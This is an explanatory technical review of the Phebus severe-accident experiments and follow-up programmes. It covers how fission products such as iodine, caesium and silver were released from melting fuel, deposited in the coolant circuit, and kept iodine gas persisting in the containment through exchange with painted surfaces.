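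The simplest codes use a formula known as CORSOR, in which an element leaves the fuel in proportion to what remains:

dF/dt = k(1 − F), with k = k₀ exp(−Q/RT)

F is the share already released, and each element has its own k₀ and Q. If k is 5 per cent a minute, 39 per cent of the element has been released after ten minutes and 95 per cent after an hour. The formula needs only the temperature, which makes it fast and easy to fit to small tests. But it leaves out the gas around the fuel, other materials touching the fuel, and whether the fuel is still a pellet or already a molten pool. Clément and Zeyen note that some codes that use this approach release volatile elements too quickly at the beginning.

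Plumecocq, Kissane and colleagues, in *Fission-Product Release Modelling in the ASTEC Integral Code*, describe a method with more physics in it. ELSA, the release module of ASTEC, treats each grain as a sphere of radius r from which volatile atoms diffuse with a coefficient D. Early on, the released share is

F ≈ 6√(Dt/πr²) − 3Dt/r²

For example, when Dt/r² reaches 0.01, 31 per cent has been released. Releasing twice as much takes roughly four times as long. Later the release follows the CORSOR pattern, with k equal to π²D/r². Unlike CORSOR's constants, D depends on how far steam has oxidised the fuel as well as on temperature. ELSA assumes, based on VERCORS and a similar Japanese programme, that fuel releases all its remaining volatile elements at once when it liquefies.

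ELSA modelled the release of volatile fission products in FPT1 well, except for antimony, which reacts with the cladding. Half of the volatile material escaped during the oxidation runaway. ELSA models semi-volatile elements less well because their release depends on which compound evaporates, and its results for molybdenum in the VERCORS tests were sometimes poor.

### Early caesium and missing barium

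FPT0 released volatile fission products surprisingly early. In fuel from a power plant, some of these products have reached the edges of the grains during years of operation and can escape quickly, but the almost fresh FPT0 fuel still held nearly all of them inside its grains. In *Preliminary Interpretation of the PHEBUS FPT0 Test with the MFPR V1.0 Code*, Davidovich (1999) calculated releases that were too low when he treated the fuel as solid, and had to switch on the code's option for liquefied fuel. In *Fission product release in the first two Phebus tests FPT0 and FPT1*, Dubourg, Faure-Geors and colleagues (2005) likewise concluded that molten zirconium must have dissolved the FPT0 fuel, mainly along the grain boundaries, though they could explain most of the release in FPT1 without such dissolution.

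The case for early melting weakened when a newer version of MFPR reproduced the early burst in FPT0 with solid fuel. In that version, gas bubbles move more easily through the grains during rapid heating. Mueller and colleagues, who report the result, do not rule out that early melting contributed. The shrunken pellets prove that metal dissolved fuel at some point in the test, but not that it did so during the burst.

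A lack of steam can also cause fuel to release caesium early. In the second part of the study of FPT2, Dubourg, Barrachin and colleagues (2014) found that the temperature and low oxygen supply during the steam shortage could release a large share of the caesium, even though the fuel's burn-up was fairly low.

The molten pool released only a small share of the fission products in either of the first two tests. Only a small surface of the pool is exposed to the gas, and much of the volatile material has left before the pool forms. In FPT0, caesium release had practically stopped 19 minutes before the operators shut the reactor down, apart from a brief burst when the pool slumped afterwards. In a plant, most of the iodine and caesium can therefore already be on its way to the containment while the core is still collapsing.

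Far less barium escaped from the fuel in Phebus than in small-scale tests on heated fuel samples. Researchers attribute the difference to zirconium from the cladding and probably iron from the steel parts, which bind barium in compounds that hardly evaporate. A formula fitted to the small-scale tests therefore overestimates how much barium an accident would release.

### Silver from the control rod

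The control rod failed before the fuel did. Its alloy of silver, indium and cadmium, which melts at about 830°C, was held in a steel tube inside a zirconium guide tube. Pressure from the evaporating cadmium pushed the steel against the zirconium, and the two metals reacted. This opened small leaks at about 1,130°C, which released little more than cadmium vapour. Once the steel melted at about 1,460°C, the guide tube failed and the alloy ran to the bottom of the bundle within seconds. About 85 per cent of it ended up there.

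In FPT0, 12 per cent of the silver, about 57 grams, evaporated and left the bundle, while ATHLET-CD calculated 2 per cent. For FPT1, ELSA calculated 4 per cent, compared with a measured value of about 15 per cent. The measurements are uncertain, by up to a factor of two in FPT0, but this is not enough to explain the differences. Plumecocq and colleagues explain that in their calculation the alloy reaches the cool lower part of the bundle too soon to evaporate much, and that the model needs a better description of the surface from which the alloy evaporates. The error matters beyond the bundle because silver binds iodine in the sump water.

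### Rubble, air and boron carbide

The rubble bed in FPT4 contained no metallic zirconium, so the test could show how the oxides behave on their own. Mueller and colleagues conclude from it that a mixture of pure oxides is unlikely to melt evenly as it approaches 2800 K. But the bundle tests left an evenly mixed melt, which supports the view that metal helped liquefy the rods.

Analysts could reproduce the bed temperatures by assuming that the fuel swelled, closed some of the gaps and diverted the steam. When Clément and Zeyen wrote in 2005, examiners were still looking for evidence of such swelling in the fragments. The assumption may be right, but a model that matches one test only with this assumption has not yet passed an independent check.

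ELSA makes the rough assumption that elements that hardly evaporate leave the fuel in the same proportion as the uranium. Uranium escapes as an oxide, UO₃, whose vapour pressure nearly triples when the oxygen in the gas increases tenfold. Plumecocq and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may overestimate the release of some elements, including zirconium.

IRSN, the CEA and EDF followed Phebus with smaller tests in the International Source Term Programme, which Clément and Zeyen described as it was starting. VERDON, a new hot-cell facility at Cadarache, was to replace VERCORS, which had closed at the end of 2002. Its first four tests were to cover high burn-up uranium fuel, fuel containing plutonium, and fuel exposed to air.

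Air can reach the fuel after the melt has broken through the reactor vessel, or when a spent fuel storage pool loses its water. None of the Phebus tests covered this. In air, ruthenium forms volatile oxides, and a core may release 10 to 50 times as much of it as in steam. The short-lived isotope ruthenium-103 is about as harmful as iodine, and ruthenium-106 is comparable to caesium over the medium term. The MOZART tests were to measure how quickly air reacts with cladding between 800 and 1,200°C. Nitrogen complicates the reaction at these temperatures because the zirconium in the cladding also forms a nitride when oxygen runs short, and the nitride can later burn and make the surface flake off.

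BECARRE was the counterpart to FPT3, the Phebus test with a boron carbide control rod. The researchers planned to heat rods about 30 centimetres long and identify the gases released when steam reacts with the carbide. These include hydrogen, carbon oxides, boric acids and possibly methane. Methane was the main concern because it might react with iodine to form organic compounds, which the filters on French containments hardly retain.

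## What happened to iodine and caesium on the way through the coolant circuit

Nearly everything that left a Phebus bundle, apart from some uranium oxide, probably left as vapour. Most deposits in the circuit formed in the two places where the gas cooled abruptly, just above the bundle and in the steam generator tube.

Gas can hold only a limited amount of each vapour, and that limit falls as the gas cools. The excess condenses on the pipe wall or on particles already in the gas. If the gas cools fast enough, the vapour also forms new particles, which start out extremely small, then collide and stick together. By Point C, the sampling station at the end of the hot line, most of the particle mass was in clumps of about 0.5 to 1.2 micrometres in FPT0 and 1.5 to 2 micrometres in FPT1. The clumps contained a mixture of fuel, control rod metals and fission products, so chemically different elements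 travelled and settled together.

The main process that brought such particles to the wall of the steam generator tube was thermophoresis, the drift of particles towards a colder surface. Gas molecules strike a particle harder on its hot side than on its cold side, and push it along at a speed of

v = −K (ν/T) dT/dx

where ν is the gas's viscosity divided by its density, T is the absolute temperature, and dT/dx is the rate at which the temperature changes with distance. K depends on the particle's size and how well it conducts heat, and is a few tenths for particles like those in Phebus. At the tube entrance this gives a drift of roughly a centimetre a second, while the gas rushes past at more than ten metres a second.

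The temperature difference that moves the particles also cools the gas, so the cooling alone gives an estimate of the total deposit. If the gas enters at T₁ and leaves at T₂, the share of particles that gets through is about (T₂/T₁)^(K·Pr), where Pr, the Prandtl number, is close to 1 for steam. If K·Pr is 0.4 and the gas cools from 973 K to 423 K (700°C to 150°C), about 28 per cent of the particles stick. The tube's length and the flow rate do not affect this estimate as long as the gas cools completely. This helps explain why codes that divide the tube into only a few segments calculate much the same deposit as more detailed ones.

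### Where each element settled

The table uses values compiled by Jones and colleagues. The first column of figures gives shares of the material that left the bundle, and the other two give shares of the material that entered the steam generator tube. There are no measurements of the deposits just above the FPT0 bundle.

| Element | Settled just above the bundle, FPT1 | Settled in the tube, FPT0 | Settled in the tube, FPT1 |
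|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine | 3% | 27% | 24% |
| Caesium | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Silver | About 50% | 14% | 16% |

Silver condensed early and travelled on as particles. Iodine passed through the hot line as vapour and condensed near the entrance of the steam generator tube, as did cadmium from the control rod. In both tests a little under two-thirds of the iodine in the bundle reached the containment vessel. In FPT1 the tube retained about as much molybdenum as iodine, which is puzzling because the molybdenum compounds that analysts expect there are solid at 700°C.

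Caesium was also the only element to stick noticeably in the horizontal part of the hot line, where 4.5 per cent of the FPT0 release stayed. It probably reacted with the oxide layer on the pipe's nickel alloy, Inconel. Analysts had expected tellurium, in the form of tin telluride, to react with this alloy too. Hardly any did, so many analysts switched off the part of the model that predicted the reaction.

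### Half the expected deposit in the steam generator

Codes typically calculate that about 30 per cent of the particles entering the steam generator tube stay there, twice the measured share. Above the bundle, they typically underestimate the deposit, giving about half the measured amount. Clément and Zeyen report that SOPHAEROS, the part of ASTEC that models the circuit, calculates overall retention well. Some of that agreement must come from the two errors cancelling.

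A likely cause of the error above the bundle is that many codes use formulas for settled flow, but gas that has just entered a pipe loses heat and vapour to the wall faster than it does further along. Allowing for this, and even doubling the rate of transfer to the wall, brought the calculated deposit closer to the measurement but still left it too low.

The discrepancy in the steam generator is harder to explain, because deposition in a tube with known gas and wall temperatures is a simple problem and earlier experiments had validated the models for it. Analysts examined the effects of rough walls, irregular particles and different particle sizes. They also questioned whether the usual formula for K holds when the gas is 550 degrees hotter than the wall. None of these explained the discrepancy, and most analysts came to favour resuspension, in which the flow lifts deposits off the wall.

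The purge after FPT0 gave direct evidence that flow through the circuit can remove deposits. At a flow similar to that in the test, it removed about a quarter of the deposits in the tube, which were dry and fluffy. Examiners also found no significant deposits at sharp bends, where codes had predicted that particles would hit the wall and stick. But losing a quarter of a 30 per cent deposit leaves 22 per cent, and half would have to come off to reach the measured 15 per cent. The loosest material may have come off during the test itself, but nobody measured this.

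Models based on earlier experiments predict no resuspension at such low gas speeds. Supporters of the resuspension explanation therefore suggest a trigger, such as pressure pulses from the collapsing bundle. FPT1 is harder to explain this way, because the gas moved more slowly and the codes' predictions were at least as far off. Jones and colleagues add that liquid caesium hydroxide should have stuck the FPT1 deposits to the wall. This objection looks weak, because the tube wall was at 150°C, well below the melting point of 342°C that they give for the hydroxide.

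Two refinements reduced the error without assuming any resuspension. Calculating the flow in two dimensions clearly improved the match for FPT0, but less so for FPT1. The University of Pisa used the ECART code to track the materials in the particles separately, and calculated a deposit of 17 per cent for FPT1, compared with a measured 14 per cent. This result merits further study, but it is only one calculation, and the recovered particles were so well mixed that tracking the materials separately should have made little difference. ECART also predicted that 10 per cent of the aerosol would stick in the steam generator bend, where examiners found almost none. In 2015 Jones and colleagues still considered the problem unresolved.

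Jones and colleagues conclude that cold steam generator tubes would reduce the amount of radioactive material reaching the containment by only 15 to 30 per cent, and that a surge in the flow could dislodge deposits. They advise against relying on this retention to manage an accident.

### Caesium and molybdenum

In FPT1, much of the caesium had already condensed by the end of the hot line, at 700°C. Older codes such as MELCOR assumed that iodine would combine with caesium to form caesium iodide, and that the rest of the caesium would become caesium hydroxide (CsOH). The gas contained about nine caesium atoms for every iodine atom, so most of the caesium would have become hydroxide. At such low concentrations, the hydroxide would have remained a vapour at 700°C.

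A less volatile compound must account for this, and calculations point to caesium molybdate, which is solid at 700°C:

2 CsOH + MoO₃ → Cs₂MoO₄ + H₂O

Over the whole of FPT1, nearly as many molybdenum atoms as caesium atoms passed Point C, which is about twice the molybdenum this reaction needs. But the molybdenum came out somewhat later, so some of the early caesium may well have travelled as hydroxide.

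Hydroxide alone cannot explain where the caesium settled in the Phebus tests, but no instrument identified the caesium compound, and rhenium from the thermocouple sheaths may have bound some of the caesium. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Findings and Use of Results from Phébus-FP Tests* is therefore more definite than the measurements justify when it states that caesium leaves the fuel as molybdate vapour and that any hydroxide reaching the containment comes from re-evaporated deposits.

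Caesium molybdate condenses more readily than caesium hydroxide, so more caesium stays in the pipes. The caesium that reaches the sump is also much less effective at keeping the water alkaline than hydroxide would be.

Caesium deposited in the pipes can move again later. After the operators shut down the reactor in FPT1, steam kept flowing and about a quarter of the caesium in the hot part of the circuit moved on to the steam generator. No other measured fission product or control rod element moved with it. The caesium must have evaporated, most likely as hydroxide, because a flow that lifted whole particles off the walls would have carried the other elements too. Earlier, during the second burst of oxidation, more caesium had left the steam generator tube than had entered it.

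Laboratory tests on pipe deposits confirmed that a change in the gas is enough to release caesium. Caesium could therefore keep reaching the containment after the core has stopped releasing it. Gouëllo and Kärkelä (2021) write in *Investigation on Revaporization from CsI Deposited Particles in the Primary Circuit* that the 2011 Fukushima accident drew new attention to such delayed releases. Jones and colleagues found no calculation of FPT0 or FPT1 that handled the exchange between wall and gas satisfactorily.

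### Iodine that reached the containment as gas

If molybdenum binds the caesium, iodine has to combine with something else. In FPT0 and FPT1, the control rod supplied plenty of silver, indium and cadmium. Cadmium iodide boils at 742°C, so some of it is vapour in the hot line and condenses in the steam generator, which fits the deposits of cadmium and iodine. The NRC also considers cadmium iodide a more common form of particulate iodine than caesium iodide in the three tests with silver-indium-cadmium rods.

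Most codes calculate these compounds by assuming chemical equilibrium, the state a mixture reaches when its reactions have had time to finish. For the later phases of FPT0 and FPT1, equilibrium calculations predict very little gaseous iodine at 150°C, mostly in the form of hydrogen iodide.

The measurements showed more gaseous iodine than that. In both tests, the gaseous share of the iodine was high at first, then fell. Late in FPT0, iodine gas leaving the circuit still made up about 2 per cent of the iodine that had entered the steam generator tube. In FPT1, the gaseous share was 4 per cent towards the end of the oxidation runaway and only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent later, although the gas samples did not fully agree.

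If the containment leaked early in an accident, iodine gas could account for most of the release apart from the noble gases, even if only a few per cent of the iodine left the circuit as gas. In 2005 Clément and Zeyen named the amount of iodine gas leaving the circuit as one of two poorly known quantities in IRSN's estimates of releases from French plants.

One explanation for the gaseous iodine early in the tests is that the control rod had not yet released much cadmium for the iodine to react with. When analysts shifted the cadmium release within the limits of the measurements, the calculated share of gas varied widely. This explanation works less well for the later phases, when there was more than enough cadmium.

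The alternative, which Clément and Zeyen considered the most likely, is that the reactions were too slow to reach equilibrium. The gas cooled by more than 500 degrees in the less than one second it took to pass through the first leg of the steam generator tube, and reactions are slower when the gas is colder or the reactants are more dilute. Fission products were much more dilute in FPT0, which used almost fresh fuel, and its late gas share was roughly ten times that of FPT1. This comparison supports the hypothesis but does not prove it. Published vapour pressures for some of the compounds differ by orders of magnitude, so even an equilibrium calculation could not reliably predict such a small remainder.

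### FPT3 without silver or cadmium

The effect was much larger in FPT3, the last test, which had a boron carbide control rod. Boron carbide forms boric acids when it reacts with steam (Haste, Payot and colleagues, 2012, *Study of boron behaviour in the primary circuit of water reactors*). According to *Phébus FPT3*, most of the iodine in the containment atmosphere was gaseous until the operators closed off the vessel. The concentration of gaseous iodine then fell quickly as the painted condensers absorbed it.

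The control rod is the most obvious explanation for the larger amount of iodine gas in FPT3. FPT2 and FPT3 both ran short of steam, and apart from the control rod materials, their aerosols contained very similar mixtures of elements. FPT2 also had boron in the circuit, from the boric acid in its steam, so adding boron cannot be the whole explanation. FPT3 lacked an abundant supply of silver, indium and cadmium to turn the iodine into compounds that condense. This is good evidence that the metals in the usual control rod had limited the amount of iodine gas in the earlier tests. However, only one test used boron carbide, and its results cannot separate the effects of the missing metals from those of molybdenum, boron and slow reactions.

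### What the CHIP experiments found

IRSN built the CHIP facility at Cadarache to study these effects a few elements at a time. Researchers inject vapours into a stream of steam and inert gas at about 1,600°C, cool the mixture to 150°C within seconds, and measure how much iodine passes through the filters as gas.

The first series used only iodine and caesium hydroxide, with two to three caesium atoms for each iodine atom. After eight seconds in the line, all the iodine had formed caesium iodide, and the researchers detected no iodine gas at 150°C. Slow reactions alone therefore did not keep iodine gaseous when caesium was available to react with it.

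In *Experimental Study of the [B, CS, I, O, H]*, Gregoire and Mutelle then added a third element, either boron or molybdenum, on a larger line, a tube 3.5 metres long and 63 millimetres wide. With 19 boron atoms for each caesium atom, only about 1 per cent of the iodine was gaseous. With at least two molybdenum atoms for each caesium atom, 65 per cent of the injected iodine reached the gas traps at the outlet. The traps contained no measurable caesium or molybdenum, so leaking particles can't explain the result. In the boron test, the main filter failed and the researchers had to rely on the sampling lines.

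In *Chemistry of Iodine and Aerosol Composition in the Primary Circuit*, Gouëllo, Mutelle and colleagues used a smaller rig to evaporate caesium iodide and molybdenum oxide together at six ratios, from no molybdenum to nearly five molybdenum atoms per caesium atom. The share of iodine in gas form rose with the proportion of molybdenum. Using Raman spectroscopy, which identifies compounds by how they scatter laser light, they found several caesium molybdates in the deposits. Phebus could not provide this direct chemical evidence, although the evidence comes from a much simpler mixture.

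For these tests, SOPHAEROS calculated the total amount of iodine gas fairly well when it assumed equilibrium, but it made only 12 per cent of that gas molecular iodine (I₂), while the measured share was always above half. When 41 reactions between iodine, oxygen and hydrogen ran at realistic speeds in the calculation, the share rose to 90 per cent and the total barely changed. In this mixture, then, molybdenum largely determined how much iodine stayed gaseous, and the speed of the reactions affected which gas it formed. *Study of the iodine kinetics in thermal conditions of a RCS* likewise concludes that an equilibrium calculation cannot give iodine's chemical form.

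The results with boron are less consistent. On the small rig, boron raised the gas share well above the 5 per cent or less that SOPHAEROS calculated, whereas the larger line produced only about 1 per cent. The larger line had 2.3 caesium atoms for each iodine atom, compared with one on the small rig. The extra caesium could explain the difference, but the two setups also differed in other ways. Gouëllo and colleagues suspect that SOPHAEROS is missing some of the compounds that caesium forms with boron.

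The effect of molybdenum also depends on the surrounding gas. *Studies on the role of molybdenum on iodine transport in the RCS* found that molybdenum increases the amount of iodine gas in oxidising conditions, but caesium iodide remains the main form of iodine when hydrogen dominates. FPT3 ran short of steam for part of the test, so molybdenum may not explain all of its iodine gas.

Jones and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody could yet calculate the gaseous share accurately. A prediction for a plant needs the proportions of iodine, caesium, molybdenum, cadmium and boron in the gas from minute to minute, and codes still calculate the release from control rods poorly. Molybdenum and iodine also left the small Phebus bundle at different times, but in a full core, releases from different stages overlap, so the two could be present in the same pipe together.

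## Why iodine gas persisted in the containment

Before Phebus, engineers expected very little iodine to stay in the containment air for long. Particles would settle, and the iodine salts in them would dissolve in the sump. Iodine gas would stick to surfaces or break down, and the products would also end up in the sump. *Iodine Behaviour in Containment*, by Lemire, Paquette and colleagues, predicted that at equilibrium a litre of water would hold more than 10,000 times as much inorganic iodine as a litre of gas.

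The only recognised way for iodine to return to the containment air was from the sump water. Radiation splits water into reactive fragments, which convert dissolved iodide into molecular iodine (I₂) that can evaporate. This conversion is fast in acidic water and very slow in alkaline water. According to the NRC, analysts assumed that iodine gas would fall to a level too low to matter for safety as long as the sump stayed alkaline.

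In Phebus the particles left the air roughly as calculated, but some of the iodine gas stayed for days.

### How the particles settled

In both FPT0 and FPT1, the mass of particles in the air dropped within about 1,000 seconds of its last big peak. While the condensers were cold, steam flowing towards them carried particles along, a process called diffusiophoresis. Once the operators heated the condensers and stopped the condensation, the remaining particles sank. Most of the material ended up on the vessel floor, and most of the rest on the condensers. The walls collected only about 2 per cent in FPT1.

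Codes that treat the vessel as a single well-mixed volume predicted this removal quite well, and Jones and colleagues found that dividing the vessel into many volumes did not improve the results for average conditions. The calculations were less accurate for settling. About 90 grams had settled by 30,000 seconds into FPT1, while the calculated values ranged from 40 to 110 grams. The calculated particles also tended to be too small, so they sank too slowly. The JRC obtained a good match by adjusting the particle density to 7,000 kilograms per cubic metre, but nobody had measured the density.

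### Gas that stopped falling

The concentration of iodine gas peaked while the fuel was breaking down fastest, then fell almost exponentially. The drop was especially steep in FPT3, where about 80 per cent of the iodine had entered the vessel as gas. But in all four bundle tests the concentration then levelled off and stayed level for up to 96 hours, until measurements ended.

Clément and Zeyen give the average share of the bundle's iodine that was in the containment vessel's gas during the first two tests. It was 0.063 ± 0.032 per cent in FPT0, and 0.055 ± 0.012 and 0.094 ± 0.019 per cent in two different stretches of FPT1. Both FPT1 averages fall within the FPT0 range, so it is unclear which test had more. For FPT2 and FPT3, the NRC reports a steady level but gives no percentage. By the end of FPT0 and FPT1, most of the gaseous iodine was organic iodide, such as methyl iodide (CH₃I).

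These shares don't rule out the sump as the source. The vessel held a hundred times as much gas as water by volume, so even if iodine were 10,000 times more concentrated in the water than in the air, about 1 per cent of it would still be in the air. The gas's response to changes in the sump is stronger evidence against the sump. The iodine concentration in the air levelled off whether the water was at pH 5 or pH 9. It fell when the operators heated the sump to evaporate water, and rose when they let steam condense into it. The reverse should have happened if iodine had been coming out of the water.

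### Silver in the sump

In FPT0 and FPT1 there was also very little dissolved iodine left to evaporate, because silver from the control rod had reached the sump. Silver reacts with molecular iodine,

2 Ag + I₂ → 2 AgI

and silver iodide hardly dissolves in water. There was far more silver than the reaction needed. Even if only 1 per cent of the 57 grams of silver released in FPT0 reached the water, silver atoms would have outnumbered iodine atoms by at least 40 to 1.

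Clément, Cantrel and colleagues (2007), in *State of the Art Report on Iodine Chemistry*, confirm that excess silver seems to suppress iodine release efficiently. They add that little is known about the chemical and physical form of the silver that reacts, or about whether its particles stay mixed in the water or sink. Both affect how far the result applies to a plant, where the sump is much larger and deeper.

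Silver also limits what can be learned from comparing acid and alkaline sumps, because in the acid sumps of FPT0 and FPT1 it had already bound the iodine that alkaline water would otherwise have held back. These tests therefore do not show that keeping the sump alkaline is pointless, especially in a plant without silver in its control rods. The NRC concludes that the sump probably played no part in the steady gas level in any of the tests. The evidence supports this well for FPT0, FPT1 and FPT2, where either silver or a high pH held the iodine in the water. FPT3 had an acid sump and a control rod without silver, so the sump is harder to rule out in that test.

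### From paint to air and back

The NRC's explanation centres on the epoxy paint on the condensers. Molecular iodine reacts with this paint, and heating the paint does not easily release it. Iodine from particles can also reach the paint. Steam condenses on painted surfaces as a thin film of water, and chemicals in the sump do not affect the film's acidity. Radiation acidifies the film by producing nitric acid from the air, and in a plant the breakdown of cable insulation can add hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. In the acid film, radiation turns dissolved iodide into molecular iodine, which the paint absorbs.

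Radiation then drives some of the absorbed iodine out of the paint, partly as molecular iodine and partly as organic iodide, whose carbon comes from the paint. In the air, radiation and heat break both gases down into particles of iodine oxide. These start at about 0.01 micrometres and grow to about 0.1 micrometres if there is little other aerosol for them to stick to. They drift to the walls of the Phebus vessel before they can sink to its floor, which would take days for particles this small. On the walls they dissolve in films of water, and the paint can take up their iodine again.

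Researchers already knew parts of this chemistry. Beahm, Shockley and Culberson had described organic iodides as a dynamic system in which iodine moved between gas, surfaces and water at poorly known rates. In earlier Canadian experiments that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency proposed for comparing computer codes, painted surfaces had always made organic iodides a significant part of the volatile iodine. Phebus added evidence that this exchange could maintain the concentration of iodine in the gas for days while the sump contributed little or nothing.

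### Why the level is steady

A single equation shows how such an exchange produces a plateau. Let C be the amount of iodine gas in the air, S the amount that surfaces release per hour, and k the fraction of the gas that disappears per hour, by breaking down or by sticking to surfaces. Then

dC/dt = S − kC

If S and k are constant, the solution is

C(t) = S/k + (C₀ − S/k) exp(−kt)

where C₀ is the amount at the start. The exponential term dies away and leaves C = S/k, the amount at which release and removal are equal. Without a source, S is zero and the gas disappears.

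Zhang (2012) calculated that radiation converts nearly all organic iodide into oxides within a few hours. A k of 0.5 per hour, which removes 95 per cent of the gas in six hours, is therefore a plausible value. To hold the air at 0.06 per cent of the bundle's iodine, about the level in FPT0, the surfaces would have to supply 0.03 per cent an hour. If the gas starts at 2 per cent, the equation gives these amounts:

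| Time | With a supply of 0.03% an hour | Without a supply |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 6 hours | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| 12 hours | 0.065% | 0.005% |
| 24 hours | 0.060% | 0.00001% |

The two cases are hard to tell apart for the first six hours, but after a day they differ by a factor of about 5,000. A short experiment could easily have missed the plateau.

The paint held enough iodine to sustain the gas. According to the NRC, more than 15 per cent of the iodine that entered the vessel interacted with painted surfaces. In the first two tests, that would be about a tenth of all the iodine in the bundle. Supplying 0.03 per cent of the bundle's iodine an hour would remove only 0.3 per cent of the iodine on the paint each hour, and much of that returns.

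S also depends on how much iodine the paint has absorbed. If twice as much iodine gas reaches the paint early in an accident, the plateau will be about twice as high. This helps explain why Clément and Zeyen link the level days later to the gas that arrived early from the coolant circuit.

Any steady supply of iodine would produce the plateau that the equation describes, so the claim that paint was the source depends on experiments that study paint separately.

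### What EPICUR, PARIS and BIP tested

In IRSN's EPICUR facility, researchers expose iodine-loaded paint samples to gamma rays from cobalt-60 while gas of controlled temperature and humidity flows past. They separate the iodine in the outgoing gas into particles, molecular iodine and organic iodide. Most tests used Ripolin, an epoxy paint common in French reactors. The paint gave off a little particulate iodine and larger amounts of both gases. The release stopped when the irradiation stopped, which is the clearest evidence that radiation drives the iodine out. Tests with water showed that paint absorbs very little dissolved iodide until radiation has converted the iodide, probably into molecular iodine. A typical test lasted eight hours and some ran for more than 30, still much shorter than the plateau in Phebus.

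The PARIS tests covered the next step, the destruction of the gas in air. Framatome ANP, a reactor manufacturer, ran them for IRSN, exposing iodine to the products of irradiated air, such as ozone and nitrogen oxides, in the presence of steel, paint and silver. Earlier experiments had used only high concentrations of iodine, and Clément and colleagues warned that formulas fitted to them might not hold at the low concentrations of an accident. PARIS was meant to extend the models to that range.

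The Behaviour of Iodine Project (BIP), which the NEA organised and Canada's national nuclear laboratory ran, focused on how fast surfaces absorb iodine and how much methyl iodide irradiated paint then releases. The first phase included more than 50 tests (NEA, 2021) and showed that the amount of steam in the gas affects the absorption rate as much as temperature does. In the second phase, researchers replaced the paint with simpler polymers to find out which of its chemical groups react with iodine. Many do, and amide groups are among the more important.

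These programmes mostly used fresh paint, whereas the paint in a plant may be decades old and has absorbed radiation for years. The NRC complained that researchers were paying too little attention to ageing and to dose rate, which is how fast a sample receives radiation. The third phase of BIP, from 2016 to 2019, therefore made ageing its main subject. According to NEA's *Behaviour of Iodine Project 3* (2023), the researchers carried out nearly 100 tests. They compared fresh samples with ones painted in 2009 and 2013, and aged others artificially with radiation, heat and steam.

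Older paint generally absorbed iodine more slowly and released less methyl iodide. For Amerlock, an epoxy paint common in American containments, any single ageing treatment changed the absorption rate by less than a factor of two, but combined treatments had a larger effect. Irradiating Ripolin paint beforehand did not appear to change how fast it absorbed iodine.

Old paint could make an accident more or less severe. It absorbs iodine more slowly, which lowers k and raises the plateau, but it also releases less methyl iodide, which lowers S. The NEA says that the overall consequences still need to be assessed.

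The third phase also revealed that the silicone ring sealing the irradiation vessel was itself producing methyl iodide, especially late in a test. A new vessel without the ring gave different concentrations but the same trends with ageing. The absolute concentrations measured in the older vessel are therefore less reliable than the comparisons between samples.

The effect of dose rate is hard to predict because radiation both releases iodine from paint and destroys it in the air. If these two processes dominate and both are proportional to the dose rate, the release rate S and the removal constant k rise together and the plateau does not change. If the gas is removed mainly by sticking to surfaces, which does not require radiation, the plateau falls as the dose rate falls. A test at one dose rate cannot distinguish between these cases.

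### Other possible sources

Later work found that surfaces other than paint can also give off iodine. The STEM project, which IRSN ran from 2011 and the NEA hosted, investigated whether iodine-bearing particles stay stable under radiation (NEA, 2021). Its second phase, from 2016 to 2019, examined how the dose paint receives before and during an accident affects its release of iodine, according to a separate NEA account (2021).

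*Study of the radiolytic decomposition of CsI and CdI2 aerosols* measured how fast deposits of caesium iodide and cadmium iodide break down under radiation at 80 and 120°C. The deposits break down on steel and quartz as well as on paint. A model based on these measurements did not match the iodine gas in the Phebus vessel, probably because real particles from a melting core are much more complex than pure caesium iodide. Iodine oxides can also return iodine to the air when they decompose. Leroy and Bosland (2023), in *Study of the stability of iodine oxides (IxOy) aerosols*, distinguish several oxides, some more stable than others.

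EPICUR remained in use for a follow-up that ran from September 2020 to March 2025. NEA's *Experiments on Source Term for Delayed Releases (ESTER) Project* describes tests there on whether methane helps to form organic iodides. The third phase of BIP had found that methane and iodine produce very little methyl iodide in irradiated gas, but the measurements were too uncertain to be conclusive. The *STORM Project*, from the European nuclear research association SNETP, scheduled another EPICUR test for November 2025 to irradiate caesium iodide in gas containing hydrogen but no steam. The NEA plans to continue with FORESEEN, a project for 2026 to 2029 that shifts the emphasis to new fuels containing chromium.

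### Organic iodine and filtered venting

If pressure in the containment rises too far, operators at French plants can vent gas through a filter. They would usually do this long after the core has melted, when most particles have settled and the persistent iodine gas makes up a larger share of the iodine in the air.

Clément and colleagues report that some venting filters retain particles very well, molecular iodine poorly and organic iodides hardly at all. If methyl iodide made up 1 per cent of the iodine in the vented gas and particles made up the rest, a filter that stopped 99.9 per cent of the particles and none of the methyl iodide would let through about ten times as much iodine in organic form as in particles, and improving the particle filter further would reduce the total release only slightly.

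This is one reason research moved towards organic iodides after the first Phebus tests. Girault adds that the data and models for them were less developed than those for molecular iodine. When IRSN revised its estimates of delayed, filtered releases, the figure for organic iodine from France's larger plants (1,300 and 1,400 megawatts) rose to two or three times the old one.

A filter could catch iodine particles during venting and release some of the iodine later. *Study of the stability of CsI and iodine oxides (IOx) aerosols* found that a sand bed more than 60 centimetres deep should let through less than 1 per cent of the iodine oxide particles. But under radiation at 120°C, the oxides decomposed, and caesium iodide on the sand broke down, probably into molecular iodine. Organic iodine needs a different filter material. After the Fukushima accident, Japanese engineers developed a filter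 that absorbs it with silver zeolite, a porous mineral loaded with silver.

### Can the result be scaled up?

The NRC accepts that paint kept iodine in the air of the Phebus vessel, but it refuses to derive a number for a power plant from the experiments because they were "not scaled for containment chemistry". The vessel had far more surface per cubic metre than a reactor building. Its paint, dose rates and humidity may differ from those in a plant, and it contained no cables to give off acids and chlorine. Chlorine competes with iodine for places on the paint. In BIP, four hours of exposure to chlorine or nitrogen dioxide slowed the initial absorption of iodine to some of the lowest rates in the project.

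According to the steady-state equation, the effect of painted surface area on the plateau depends on how iodine is removed. Suppose a reactor building has a tenth as much painted surface per cubic metre as the test vessel, so that S is ten times smaller. If iodine disappears mainly by sticking to paint, k is also ten times smaller and the plateau is unchanged. If it disappears mainly by breaking down in the air, k hardly changes and the plateau is ten times lower. Predicting the level in a plant therefore requires knowing how much each process contributes, which cannot be determined from the height of the plateau in one vessel.

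Weber notes that most iodine models assume a well-mixed atmosphere. This was a fair assumption for the Phebus vessel after the steam flow stopped, but a real building has many rooms, and the Phebus results are a poor test of what happens when gas collects in one part of it.

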